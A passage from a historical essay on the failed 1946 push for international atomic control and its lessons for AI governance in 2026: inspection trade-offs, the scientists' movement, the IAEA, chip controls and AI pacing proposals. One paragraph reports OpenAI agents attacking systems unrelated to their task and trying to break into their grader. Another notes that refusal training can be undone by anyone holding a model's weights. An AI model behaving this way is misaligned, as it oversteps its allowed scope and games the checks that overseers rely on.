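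The treaty can hold only if neither side has a positive number in its column, and every row has at least one. The first two levels are safe for the Soviet Union but would not stop it from cheating. The fourth would stop it from cheating but would tempt the United States to attack. Even the third, intermediate level would tempt the Soviet Union to cheat and the United States to attack.

A way to catch cheating without learning much else would help. If satellite photographs raised the chance of catching a secret plant in the second row to 80 percent, the Soviet gain from cheating would fall to −4 and the treaty would be safe for both sides. Coe and Vaynman find that something like this happened later. A proposed freeze on nuclear weapons failed in 1964, but after satellites improved, similar talks led to an agreement in 1972. For a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, American officials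 devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

No such instruments existed in 1946. The plants themselves were relatively easy to monitor, because factories for fissile material are usually large, few and hard to disguise, as Coe and Vaynman note. But they also argue that inspection is more dangerous for a closed state, especially where the plants sit beside other secrets. The Soviet project, which relied partly on prison labor, was an extreme case.

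The danger of attack was also real. Zaidi and Dafoe list the American generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow a choice between accepting the Baruch plan and having its atomic plants bombed. An inspector's map would have been extremely useful to a military planner who could not find those plants.

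In principle, neutral inspectors could solve the problem by reporting only whether a country was complying, but both sides would have to trust them. Skobeltsyn, the physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any control organization to be "in reality, probably… American". This was a reasonable fear, given that American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq in the 1990s.

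Americans worried about inspection too. A 1951 CIA report that Coe and Vaynman quote recommended limiting inspection to protect American secrets, even though the agency thought it was the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance. Groves wanted inspectors in every house in the world, but he would not tell American war planners how many bombs the United States had.

The theory explains why the problem was so hard, but there is less evidence that the mechanism it describes decided the outcome in 1946. Coe and Vaynman's Cold War evidence begins in 1951, and in the published cables Stalin and Molotov discuss inspection without mentioning what inspectors might find. The theory also assumes that a state will give up arming if the other side offers enough in return, but Stalin may have wanted a bomb more than anything Truman could have offered him.

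### Was failure overdetermined?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have saved the talks. They point to the structural obstacles, weak support in both governments, growing tension, and confused policymaking. They think better policymaking alone would probably have made no difference. But they also say that the structural obstacles helped produce the weak support and the confusion. The causes were therefore not independent, and listing them separately makes failure look more certain than it was.

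They name five changes that might have made control possible, all of them drastic.

The first is a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position, as it might have been if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. His successors might have been more accommodating, but they would still have faced the stages in Baruch's plan. After Stalin died in 1953, the new leaders went on resisting inspection, but by then they had bombs of their own, so their resistance is weak evidence of what they would have done without any.

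The second change is less conflict over Europe and Asia, which would have made both cheating and attacking less attractive. In the invented example, this would lower the first requirement and relax the second. It is probably the most helpful change on the list, but it amounts to imagining that there was no Cold War.

Only the third, equal military power, later came close to a real test. The two countries reached agreements once their forces were roughly equal, but satellites arrived in the same period, so it is hard to separate the two effects. The later agreements also mostly limited weapons instead of abolishing them, so a little cheating mattered less. The negotiators in 1946 were attempting abolition, which needed the most inspection. A treaty with a limit above zero would have been easier, but it would have let the Soviet Union build bombs, which the Americans wanted to prevent.

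The fourth is leaders who looked further ahead and worried more about an arms race. An accurate forecast might have helped, because Truman would have had less reason to wait if he had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949. But Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that good intelligence about Soviet progress might have become a reason for war, and it could equally have led to faster bomb production.

The last is a successful American attack on the Soviet project, or some other way of stopping it by force. This would not have been an agreement, and it was not a realistic choice in 1946, when the United States had about seven bombs and knew of few targets, and the Soviet army could overrun much of Europe.

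Bohr and Stimson had asked for a direct approach to Moscow before positions hardened, which is not among the five changes. Others in Washington came to regret that it had not happened. The Secretary of the Interior told Truman in a letter (*Pages 65-66 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*) that the government had missed its chance immediately after the bomb was used. He proposed a conference of scientists from the three main allies to explore technical controls and mutual inspection. In 1948 Oppenheimer, whom Summerscales quotes, called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer", but he also criticized the United States for relying on the United Nations instead of dealing with the Soviet leaders at the highest level.

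The trade-off gives this argument some support that its advocates did not mention. In early 1945 the Soviet project was still small and had no large plants. Stalin would have given up less by promising not to build an industry than by promising to hand one over, and inspectors would have had fewer secret sites to expose. The problem grew worse every month after August 1945 because there was more to hide and more to give up.

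An early approach to the Soviet Union would have needed an American president willing to discuss a weapon he had not yet tested, and Roosevelt had already sided with Churchill against doing so. Stalin would still have had to let foreigners travel through a police state. Direct talks that left out allies would also have offended them, as Byrnes's trip to Moscow offended Britain and France. An approach in 1944 or early 1945 had a better chance than the Baruch plan of producing something modest, such as an exchange of information or a pause in building plants, but full international control would probably have failed then as well.

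## Why did the movement lose influence, and what did it leave behind?

The movement began to weaken while the UNAEC was still in its first year. The Federation had about 3,000 members at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements* by Lawrence Wittner, a historian of antinuclear campaigns. But by September 1946, a month after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, the Federation owed $10,000. It had spent only about $23,400 in the first eight months of the year, and Drueding writes that last-minute donations from members kept it running.

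The public was still willing to give money. The Emergency Committee's first appeal raised nearly $100,000, and by 1948 at least 15,000 Americans had supported the committee. But the Federation lobbied Congress, and the committee would have risked its tax exemption by paying for that. In December 1946 the Federation therefore founded a separate Association of Scientists for Atomic Education, with $13,600 from the committee. This may be why some accounts list the Federation among the committee's beneficiaries. The new association's work included helping to train teachers in New York State. The movement could now pay for education more easily than for the kind of lobbying that had worked against the May–Johnson bill.

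### Back to the laboratory

The Act also removed the movement's most urgent cause. By the summer of 1947, Congress had at least six bills before it to return control of atomic energy to the Army, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven*, so the fight was not quite over. But a civilian commission now existed and could defend itself, and scientists who had put off their careers for a year had less reason to stay in Washington.

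Groves claimed to have expected this. In an account published by the Los Alamos Study Group, he joked that after about six months of freedom "their feet began to itch", and that almost all of them returned to government research because it was too exciting to give up. But according to the same account, only a minority were really free to choose. The Federation of American Scientists explained in its January 1950 newsletter that government money had followed the scientists out of the wartime laboratories, and that the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission now dominated American science. A physicist who left Los Alamos for a university could still depend on the government for research funding, and sometimes for a security clearance.

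### Loyalty investigations

The movement's leaders carried out one of the first purges themselves. In July 1946, Representative J. Parnell Thomas was using an investigation of the Oak Ridge scientists to attack the McMahon bill, and Higinbotham worried that the FBI was watching the Federation. On July 26, two people from the Federation, probably including Higinbotham, told the Attorney General they feared that Communists were trying to take over the organization. He offered to check any names they gave him. They apparently gave him none, but two days later the National Committee on Atomic Information fired its director, Daniel Melcher, whose writings some in the Federation thought too close to the Communist line. Thirteen of the fourteen staff members resigned. Edward Condon left the Emergency Committee a week later, insisting that he was not taking sides.

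Condon soon became a target himself. He ran the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, and had helped draft the McMahon bill. Thomas became chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities after the 1946 elections, and on March 1, 1948, he issued a report calling Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) shows that the charge had little basis. The report accused Condon of nothing illegal. It relied on his contacts with foreigners and left-wing acquaintances, and on his membership in a society that exchanged openly available science with the Soviet Union. It also cited his pending clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was delayed only by a routine backlog. The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared him six days before the report, and the commission cleared him in July.

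At first the case brought scientists together. About 150 of them, including nine Nobel Prize winners, endorsed a dinner in Condon's honor, and people who could not attend sent donations to the *Bulletin*. But the House voted overwhelmingly to double the committee's budget. Condon remained under suspicion as he moved from government to industry and then to a university.

Less famous scientists had no such defenders. John Mauchly, who had helped invent the ENIAC computer, lost his clearance in January 1950, reportedly because someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, which by then had been the law for more than three years. In August 1949, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), the Senate had voted to make the FBI investigate everyone with an Atomic Energy Commission fellowship.

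Historians differ over how much the investigations contributed to the movement's decline. Alice Kimball Smith thought that scientists mostly went back to work because the United Nations talks were hopeless and because many of them could now influence policy as government advisers. Drueding gives more weight to fear, drawing on FBI files that Smith did not have in 1965. The dates support Smith's account of how the decline began, since the Federation was in debt eighteen months before Thomas attacked Condon. But the investigations help explain why the movement did not recover, because by 1950 a young physicist could lose his job for joining a lobby.

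### The charge of naivety

Many officials had stopped taking the scientists' political advice seriously well before then. George Kennan, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, met atomic scientists during a speaking tour in the summer of 1946 and reported in August that they were politically naive. In an earlier review of *One World or None*, the commentator Elmer Davis, who had run the wartime Office of War Information, found the scientists convincing on their own subject but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics".

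This was unfair to Oppenheimer, who had told Baruch's team in April that the American plan was incompatible with the Soviet system. It was fairer to Szilard. His *Letter to Stalin*, published in the *Bulletin* in late 1947, suggested that Stalin speak directly to the American people, perhaps once a month, and invite Truman to address the Soviet people just as often. Under this plan, Stalin would gradually describe a complete postwar settlement, in effect an offer, and American voters would then make their government respond. Szilard wrote that he would have published the letter even if it had "not one chance in a thousand" of serious consideration in Russia. In a comment printed with the letter, Rabinowitch predicted that readers would call Szilard naive or pro-Soviet, but thought that by then almost any approach was worth trying.

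Szilard had wanted to send the letter privately. On October 25 he asked the Attorney General for permission under the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids private citizens to deal with foreign governments over their disputes with the United States. When he did not get it, he let the *Bulletin* print the article. The correspondence he published does not support stories that the government threatened to prosecute him. He raised the Logan Act himself, and on November 13 he reported only that permission "was not granted". Still, he wrote in the letter that it carried some personal risk, which was a reasonable concern given that he had needed to ask whether sending it was legal.

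Some scientists came to accept their critics' view of what they should talk about. In May 1947 Oppenheimer advised Higinbotham that the Federation should stop acting as "prophets of doom coming out of the desert" and become a group of specialists. A year later, four members of the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education proposed sorting its public statements into facts, disputed matters and personal opinions, and presenting only the facts as the association's own. Their proposal would have made it harder to accuse the scientists of passing off politics as science. But Oppenheimer's advice suited people whom officials already consulted, while most of the Federation's members had gained influence only by applying public pressure.

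### Division and the end of the Emergency Committee

When the talks stalled, the scientists' old disagreements over what to do resurfaced. Einstein pressed harder for a world government. Urey considered a "limited" one, an alliance of countries willing to give up some sovereignty to defend themselves against totalitarian states. This was closer to a military bloc than to international control. Teller argued that if control proved unattainable, scientists had a duty to keep the country prepared for war. Others wanted to be patient with the United Nations.

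Oppenheimer had lost faith in the talks by the spring of 1947. He privately urged Frederick Osborn, the new American deputy at the UNAEC, to withdraw from them, because he did not think the Soviet government would ever open its country enough to make control safe. He had already had doubts the year before, so this was more a change of tactics than of belief. In *International Control of Atomic Energy*, Oppenheimer (1948) wrote publicly of the "frustrations and sorrows" of the negotiations.

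His conclusion was reasonable, but it left the Federation of American Scientists supporting talks that the plan's main author wanted to end. The Federation took much longer to reach a similar view. In November 1949, after the first Soviet test, its newsletter reported that the Federation's council saw little hope in negotiations that sought a perfect solution and dealt only with atomic weapons.

The Emergency Committee stopped raising money because it no longer had a clear position. Only eight of its twelve members signed its statement of April 12, 1948, which called for more education and continued faith in the United Nations. Its fundraiser, Harold Oram, wrote in May that an appeal needed an important point of view to present. The committee ended its campaign in June, weeks after the UNAEC had declared an impasse. The education association closed without the committee's money, and the National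 Committee on Atomic Information never recovered from losing it.

Szilard tried once more in 1950, with a plan for a citizens' organization to study international control. Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, agreed to lead it, and Szilard looked for regional organizers, including the Denver lawyer Byron White, who later became a Supreme Court justice. On July 5, after North Korea invaded the South, Szilard told White that everything was going very slowly and that he did not know how the war would affect the plan (Szilard 1947, a collection of letters that continues into 1950).

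The Emergency Committee dissolved in September 1951, according to SNAC's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*. Einstein and Szilard wanted to give its remaining money to the Quakers. Einstein complained that the *Bulletin*, which had once shared the committee's purpose, had become "no more than a publication of neutral information", but the *Bulletin* received the money.

### Which later institutions came from the movement?

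The *Bulletin* is the movement's most direct survivor. Rabinowitch edited it for decades, and it still warns of nuclear war, including through the Doomsday Clock, which first appeared on its cover in 1947. The Federation also survived, though according to an encyclopedia entry it had no permanent headquarters in Washington from the late 1940s until 1974. Smith credited it with guarding scientists' rights during the 1950s.

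The civilian Atomic Energy Commission can be traced to the movement almost as directly, because the scientists had helped to defeat the rival bill and write the law that created it. They had less say in what the commission did. It opened in 1947 under Lilienthal, and much of its work was making bombs. It also decided which scientists could see secret information, and in 1954 it took away Oppenheimer's clearance. Congress abolished the commission twenty years later and divided its work between other agencies.

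The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in a Nova Scotia village, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They grew directly out of a 1955 appeal by Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, but several participants had been involved in the earlier debate over international control. Rabinowitch and Szilard attended the first meeting, as did Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the physicist who had advised the Soviet delegation in 1946. In his letter to Stalin, Szilard had complained that Americans and Russians who did not represent their governments had no way to exchange ideas. The conferences provided one, although the Soviet participants could not speak as freely as the Americans.

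The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a looser connection to the movement. It grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and governments negotiated it. The March 1954 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States wanted an international agency with a pool of nuclear material for peaceful uses. Such an agency resembled one part of the proposed ADA but lacked its monopoly, and the IAEA is much weaker in other ways too.

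| Point | ADA, as the consultants proposed it | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | Owns or leases the ore and runs the plants | Governments and companies own and run them |
| National enrichment plants | Illegal | Legal if the country declares them and uses them peacefully |
| Inspection | Surveys for ore in any region; its own staff run the plants | Visits under agreements with each country; wider access only where a country accepts it |
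| Clearest warning sign | Any national dangerous plant | Missing material or an undeclared plant |
| Existing arsenals | Disappear in the final stages | Five countries may keep theirs under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The biggest difference from the ADA plan is that today's system gives other countries less warning of a bomb program. A country can legally build an enrichment plant, learn to run it, and then leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea, which had made plutonium in its own reactor, announced its withdrawal in 2003. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. IAEA inspectors visit nationally owned plants, much as Gromyko proposed in 1947. Governments accepted this system partly because it required much less of them than the ADA would have.

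The scientists' influence on the treaties of the 1960s is harder to trace. The test ban of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British tests everywhere except underground. In 1958, Linus Pauling, a trustee of the Emergency Committee, had gathered 11,000 scientists' signatures for a ban. But the campaign drew most of its strength from fear of radioactive fallout, after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has the weakest link to the movement. It addressed the movement's concern about the spread of bombs but left existing arsenals in place. Both treaties were examples of arms control. According to Krepon's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, a group of American thinkers began to work out the principles of this approach around 1960 because they considered disarmament impossible.

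### Did the protests restrain governments?

Wittner concedes that the groups of the 1940s lost members and influence quickly, but argues that by publicizing the horror of nuclear war they helped to stigmatize the bomb and made it harder for governments to use again. He also credits later protesters with contributing to the pause in testing that began in 1958, the first treaties, and many countries' decisions not to build nuclear weapons.

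Krepon explains the first years of restraint differently. Within two days of the attack on Hiroshima, Truman saw aerial photographs of the destroyed city. After Nagasaki, before any scientists' association existed, he ordered a halt to further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible to contemplate. Krepon suggests that the photographs may also have influenced Truman's refusal to use the bomb in Korea. Krepon regards that refusal as the beginning of the norm against using the bomb.

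Truman's feelings cannot explain why later presidents also refrained from using atomic weapons. The record of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 shows Eisenhower and his Secretary of State agreeing that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on using them. Both men evidently felt constrained by a stigma they did not share. This supports Wittner's claim that the stigma was real, but it doesn't show that the scientists created it. Photographs and survivors' accounts from Hiroshima could have created it without the scientists' help, and once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, fear of retaliation was another reason for caution.

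The protests did much less to limit the number of weapons, and the American stockpile grew enormously over the next twenty years. The test ban, the protesters' clearest success, ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public but let both governments keep developing weapons through underground tests. Boyer finds in *From Activism to Apathy* that public involvement with the issue of nuclear weapons then fell to a very low level and stayed there until the late 1970s.

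## How far does the precedent fit AI researchers who warn governments?

The precedent fits the AI warnings of 2026 only in part. People who build a powerful technology are again asking governments to agree on limits, and a rival great power again has reason to distrust the offer. But many of those giving the warnings run or work for companies that profit from AI, and the disaster they fear has not happened. AI is also harder to control than the bomb, because anyone who obtains a finished AI system can copy it, whereas every bomb requires its own supply of plutonium or enriched uranium.

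### Who draws the comparison?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Some cover the 1940s, while others cover deterrence, agencies such as the IAEA, or safety rules for nuclear power. Earlier works concentrated on the 1940s, and newer ones more often study the treaties and agencies that came later. Hatz suggests that this shift reflects the rapid development of AI, and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

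The lessons drawn from the atomic scientists are often narrower than a call to imitate them. Katja Grace found that Szilard's efforts to make physicists keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying at Los Alamos that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because their ideas would leak, rivals would be close behind, and there would be little time left for the research.

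In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), a study for the research organization RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux and others treat the Baruch plan as a warning. According to Hatz, they conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of bombs. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

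This is sensible advice, but the Baruch plan is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Stalin wanted his own bomb and would probably have refused a fairer plan too. The unequal offer gave him a good excuse, but its failure does not show that an equal one would have succeeded.

Other people use nuclear history to argue for opposite AI policies, taking either the Manhattan Project, begun in 1942, as a model for racing or the 1946 proposals for international control as a model for restraint. In 2024 a US government commission called for an AI program modelled on the Manhattan Project. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) used the nuclear comparison to argue for federal rules that would secure American leadership. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he called for an international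 institution to govern AI. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, offers the plan as a precedent for dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though its author is unsure which of the plan's lessons matter most.

### Warning before the disaster

| Point | Atomic scientists, 1944–46 | AI company staff and leaders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
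| When they warned | Privately before Hiroshima, publicly after it | Publicly, after minor incidents but before the disaster they fear |
| Employer | The government, and later often universities | Companies that profit from AI |
| Agreement | Broad on the bomb's power, little on the remedy | Limited on both the danger and the remedy |
| Access | Good for a few advisers; the rest won some through Congress | Very good for company heads; staff sign petitions |
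| Secrecy | Army rules, backed by criminal penalties | Companies decide much of what to publish |

In June 2026, three company heads asked Congress for more safeguards against the use of AI to make biological weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, 2026). On July 28, a group of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development is the use of AI to build better AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the signers. By the next day, there were more than 1,200 signers (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

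In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity. On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that called for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the behavior of a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). The agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours.

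The nearest counterpart from 1945 is the Franck Report, which also warned before the event. But Franck and his colleagues had to send their report through the Army, which kept it from the public until the following year. The AI researchers could publish at once, and politicians could respond within days. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) had already called the recent incidents a "warning shot".

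AI researchers still have no event like Hiroshima to cite when they warn governments. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the public had seen the bomb destroy cities before governments tried to control it, whereas there may be no such demonstration of future technologies. Several of the writers Hatz reviewed also contrast today's disagreement about AI with a unified response to the bombing in 1945.

Hiroshima convinced almost everybody that the bomb was powerful, but a year later half of Americans were not worried about it and most wanted to keep making bombs. An AI disaster would probably get researchers who warn about AI a hearing, but it might not persuade people to accept their remedy. It could also increase demand for more powerful AI to defend against the next disaster.

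### Warnings from people who profit

The heads of AI companies have a great deal of money at stake in how governments regulate them, whereas the atomic scientists had little to gain financially from international control. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote his essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was also winning the race it wanted to slow. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not think the industry should be allowed to police itself.

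David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, was harsher. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that critics worry about this because the largest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, resources that new competitors lack.

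A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a financial interest. It is more useful to ask what people would have to give up under their own proposals. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, whatever its competitors did. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Both steps involved some sacrifice, though neither committed the company to building less powerful systems.

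The companies answer Sacks that it would not work for one of them to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many people building AI thought progress might soon have to slow, but no company could risk going first. A company that stopped would lose customers and staff to its competitors, who would reach the dangerous systems anyway. The argument is reasonable but also convenient, because it lets a company call for a slowdown and keep racing until everyone else agrees.

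Amodei's proposal also protects his company's position and his country's. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes that democratic countries slow down by no more than their lead over China, and that they seek an agreement with China while keeping export controls in place (Amodei, 2026). He has security reasons for this, as Baruch did. But a Chinese official could complain, much as Gromyko did in 1946, that the leading country wants others to accept limits while it stays ahead.

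The relationship between leaders and staff is also different. In October 1945 the younger scientists achieved most of their success by opposing a bill that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported. In July 2026 Amodei signed the same statement as his employees. A united appeal attracts more attention, but it does not show whether staff would oppose their own company if it backed a weak law.

### Agreement about what?

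Most atomic scientists agreed on how bombs worked and, to within a few years, how long the American monopoly might last. They disagreed mainly about politics, but AI experts also disagree about the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that anyone can see how a bomb is dangerous, whereas the accident risks of AI may seem "subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic". The heads of four leading companies endorsed a slower pace in September, but within days ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had argued in July for spreading very capable AI widely to keep a few companies and governments from controlling the future. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) sets his position beside Amodei's call that month for mandatory safety testing.

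People who favor "pacing" mean different things by it, as people did by "international control" in 1945. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He asked Congress for risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely, and some means of pacing the most advanced systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained on December 2 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

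### At the president's table

In 1945 most of the atomic scientists could not get a memorandum to the Secretary of War. On September 29, 2026, the heads of America's leading technology companies met President Trump at the White House. Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

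Amodei was more positive and wrote that the steps recommended in the accord were similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. He also praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a voluntary accord is much weaker than anything Lilienthal's board would have accepted, since it had rejected even international inspection of national plants as inadequate.

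Zaidi and Dafoe attribute many of the atomic scientists' failures to their distance from decision-makers. The scientists could only react to the spy scandal and Baruch's appointment, because Truman and those around him determined policy. The heads of AI companies are much closer to power, but they have not won the president over. Two weeks before the accord, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed Trump's resistance, profits and foreign competition among the main obstacles to a slowdown in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Bohr had also met both Roosevelt and Churchill without changing their minds.

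Access to officials also makes people less free to criticize them. Oppenheimer asked other scientists not to embarrass the officials he was advising. The head of an AI company who wants export controls, government contracts or permission to release a product has more to lose by criticizing a president in public than Oppenheimer did. Researchers who sign petitions or resign can speak more freely, but officials have less reason to listen to them.

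### What outsiders cannot see

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed openness among the main differences between AI and the bomb, because AI research was international and largely public. The most advanced research has since become harder for outsiders to judge. In his September essay, for example, Amodei cites a redacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. He proposes letting evaluators from independent organizations work inside each company to check its safety practices and report incidents. He gives METR, which investigated the attacks by OpenAI's agents, as an example. By November, Amodei wrote, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

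Groves had also kept secret the uranium figures on which he partly based his prediction of a twenty-year monopoly. Outsiders have similar difficulty checking Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. Embedded evaluators could check the claim, but the public would still depend on what the company let the evaluators publish. Groves's forecast made officials think they had plenty of time, however, while Amodei's suggests that they have very little.

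Anthropic has a real reason to withhold methods that would speed up its competitors, since publishing them would make the AI race worse. The Army's censors also had real reasons for some of their cuts to the Franck Report, but they removed political arguments as well. Only someone who has seen the full text, such as an outside evaluator, can tell a justified cut from a political one, so it matters whether the evaluator or the company makes the final decision about what to publish.

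Individual AI researchers are freer to speak out than the atomic scientists were. Groves looked for security violations by Szilard, while the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September was in the news within days.

### Was Anthropic's bill another May–Johnson bill?

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws.

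The dispute began like the fight over the May–Johnson bill. In both cases, well-connected people drew up a law in private, and others who shared many of their aims objected once they could read it. Publication gave the critics of Anthropic's draft time to find its faults and recruit allies, as the second day of hearings had done for the Chicago scientists.

The scientists opposed the May–Johnson bill because it gave a government commission too much power over research. Critics of Anthropic's draft made almost the opposite objection, that it gave the government too little power over companies. The conflict of interest was also different. Bush, Conant and the War Department wanted to hand their own wartime system to a permanent agency, while Anthropic was helping to write the rules that it would have to obey. The Anthropic case therefore looks more like ordinary industry lobbying than like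 the quarrel of 1945.

Still, the main question in both disputes was whether to trust the people in charge. Oppenheimer was willing to in 1945, but the younger scientists were not. A draft that relies on companies to choose good evaluators raises the same question. In his November essay, Amodei called for laws requiring testing, audits and embedded evaluators, but whether these would restrain a careless company depends on who appoints the evaluators and what they have the power to stop.

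### Can chips play the part of uranium?

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan relied on uranium as a physical bottleneck. Many AI proposals would use advanced computer chips as a similar bottleneck, because training a leading AI model takes a very large number of them working together in data centers.

Hatz describes the case Girish Sastry and colleagues make for this approach, which is that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear weapons inspections, thinks that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as those inspections if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison with uranium, and there are others.

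| Point | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | A few rich deposits known in 1946; prospectors found many more | A concentrated supply chain |
| Detection | Radioactive; the plants of 1946 were huge | Not radioactive, so harder to detect |
| Civilian use in the early years | Mostly still to come | Already widespread |
| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum for a bomb | Falls as software improves |
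| Product | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with a trained model's files can copy it |

The supply of chips may be easier to control than the supply of uranium was. The assumption that rich ore would stay scarce proved wrong within about a decade. Advanced chips have to be manufactured, so a country that wanted its own supply would have to build factories, which takes years and is hard to hide. Chips also wear out and go out of date, so a government cannot rely forever on a secret stock.

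The last row of the table describes the most serious problem. A trained model is largely a set of numbers called weights. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them after a company releases them, can run the model without repeating the training and so needs far fewer chips, whereas a thief who took a bomb in 1946 would have had only that bomb. An authority that controlled every large data center could therefore still fail if a single file of weights leaked.

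Better software can undermine a treaty even without a leak, by reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous system. Suppose, with invented figures, that training one takes 80,000 chips, and a treaty lets anyone use up to 10,000 without inspection. If the number needed halves each year, it falls to 10,000 after three years, and a company could then train the system without breaking the limit. If the number fell to a tenth each year, the limit would fail within the first year. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

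International control would disrupt far more businesses now than it would have in 1946. Atomic power barely existed then, so the Acheson–Lilienthal report could propose international ownership of the industry before anyone depended on it. AI is already used throughout the economy. Taking over data centers would mean taking over machines that run search engines, hospital records and factory software, often in the same building as the work an inspector is looking for.

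AI developers can do something like denaturing by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can often train it to comply again. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the 1946 planners put too much hope in a speculative technical fix and might have foreseen this. Safeguards inside a model are useful, as denaturing was for uranium, but a treaty should not depend on them once the weights are public.

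### A plan with dates: AI 2040

The most ambitious recent scheme is Plan A, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others recommend in AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and the world delays it until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The companies then develop more powerful systems slowly, under rules that governments enforce.

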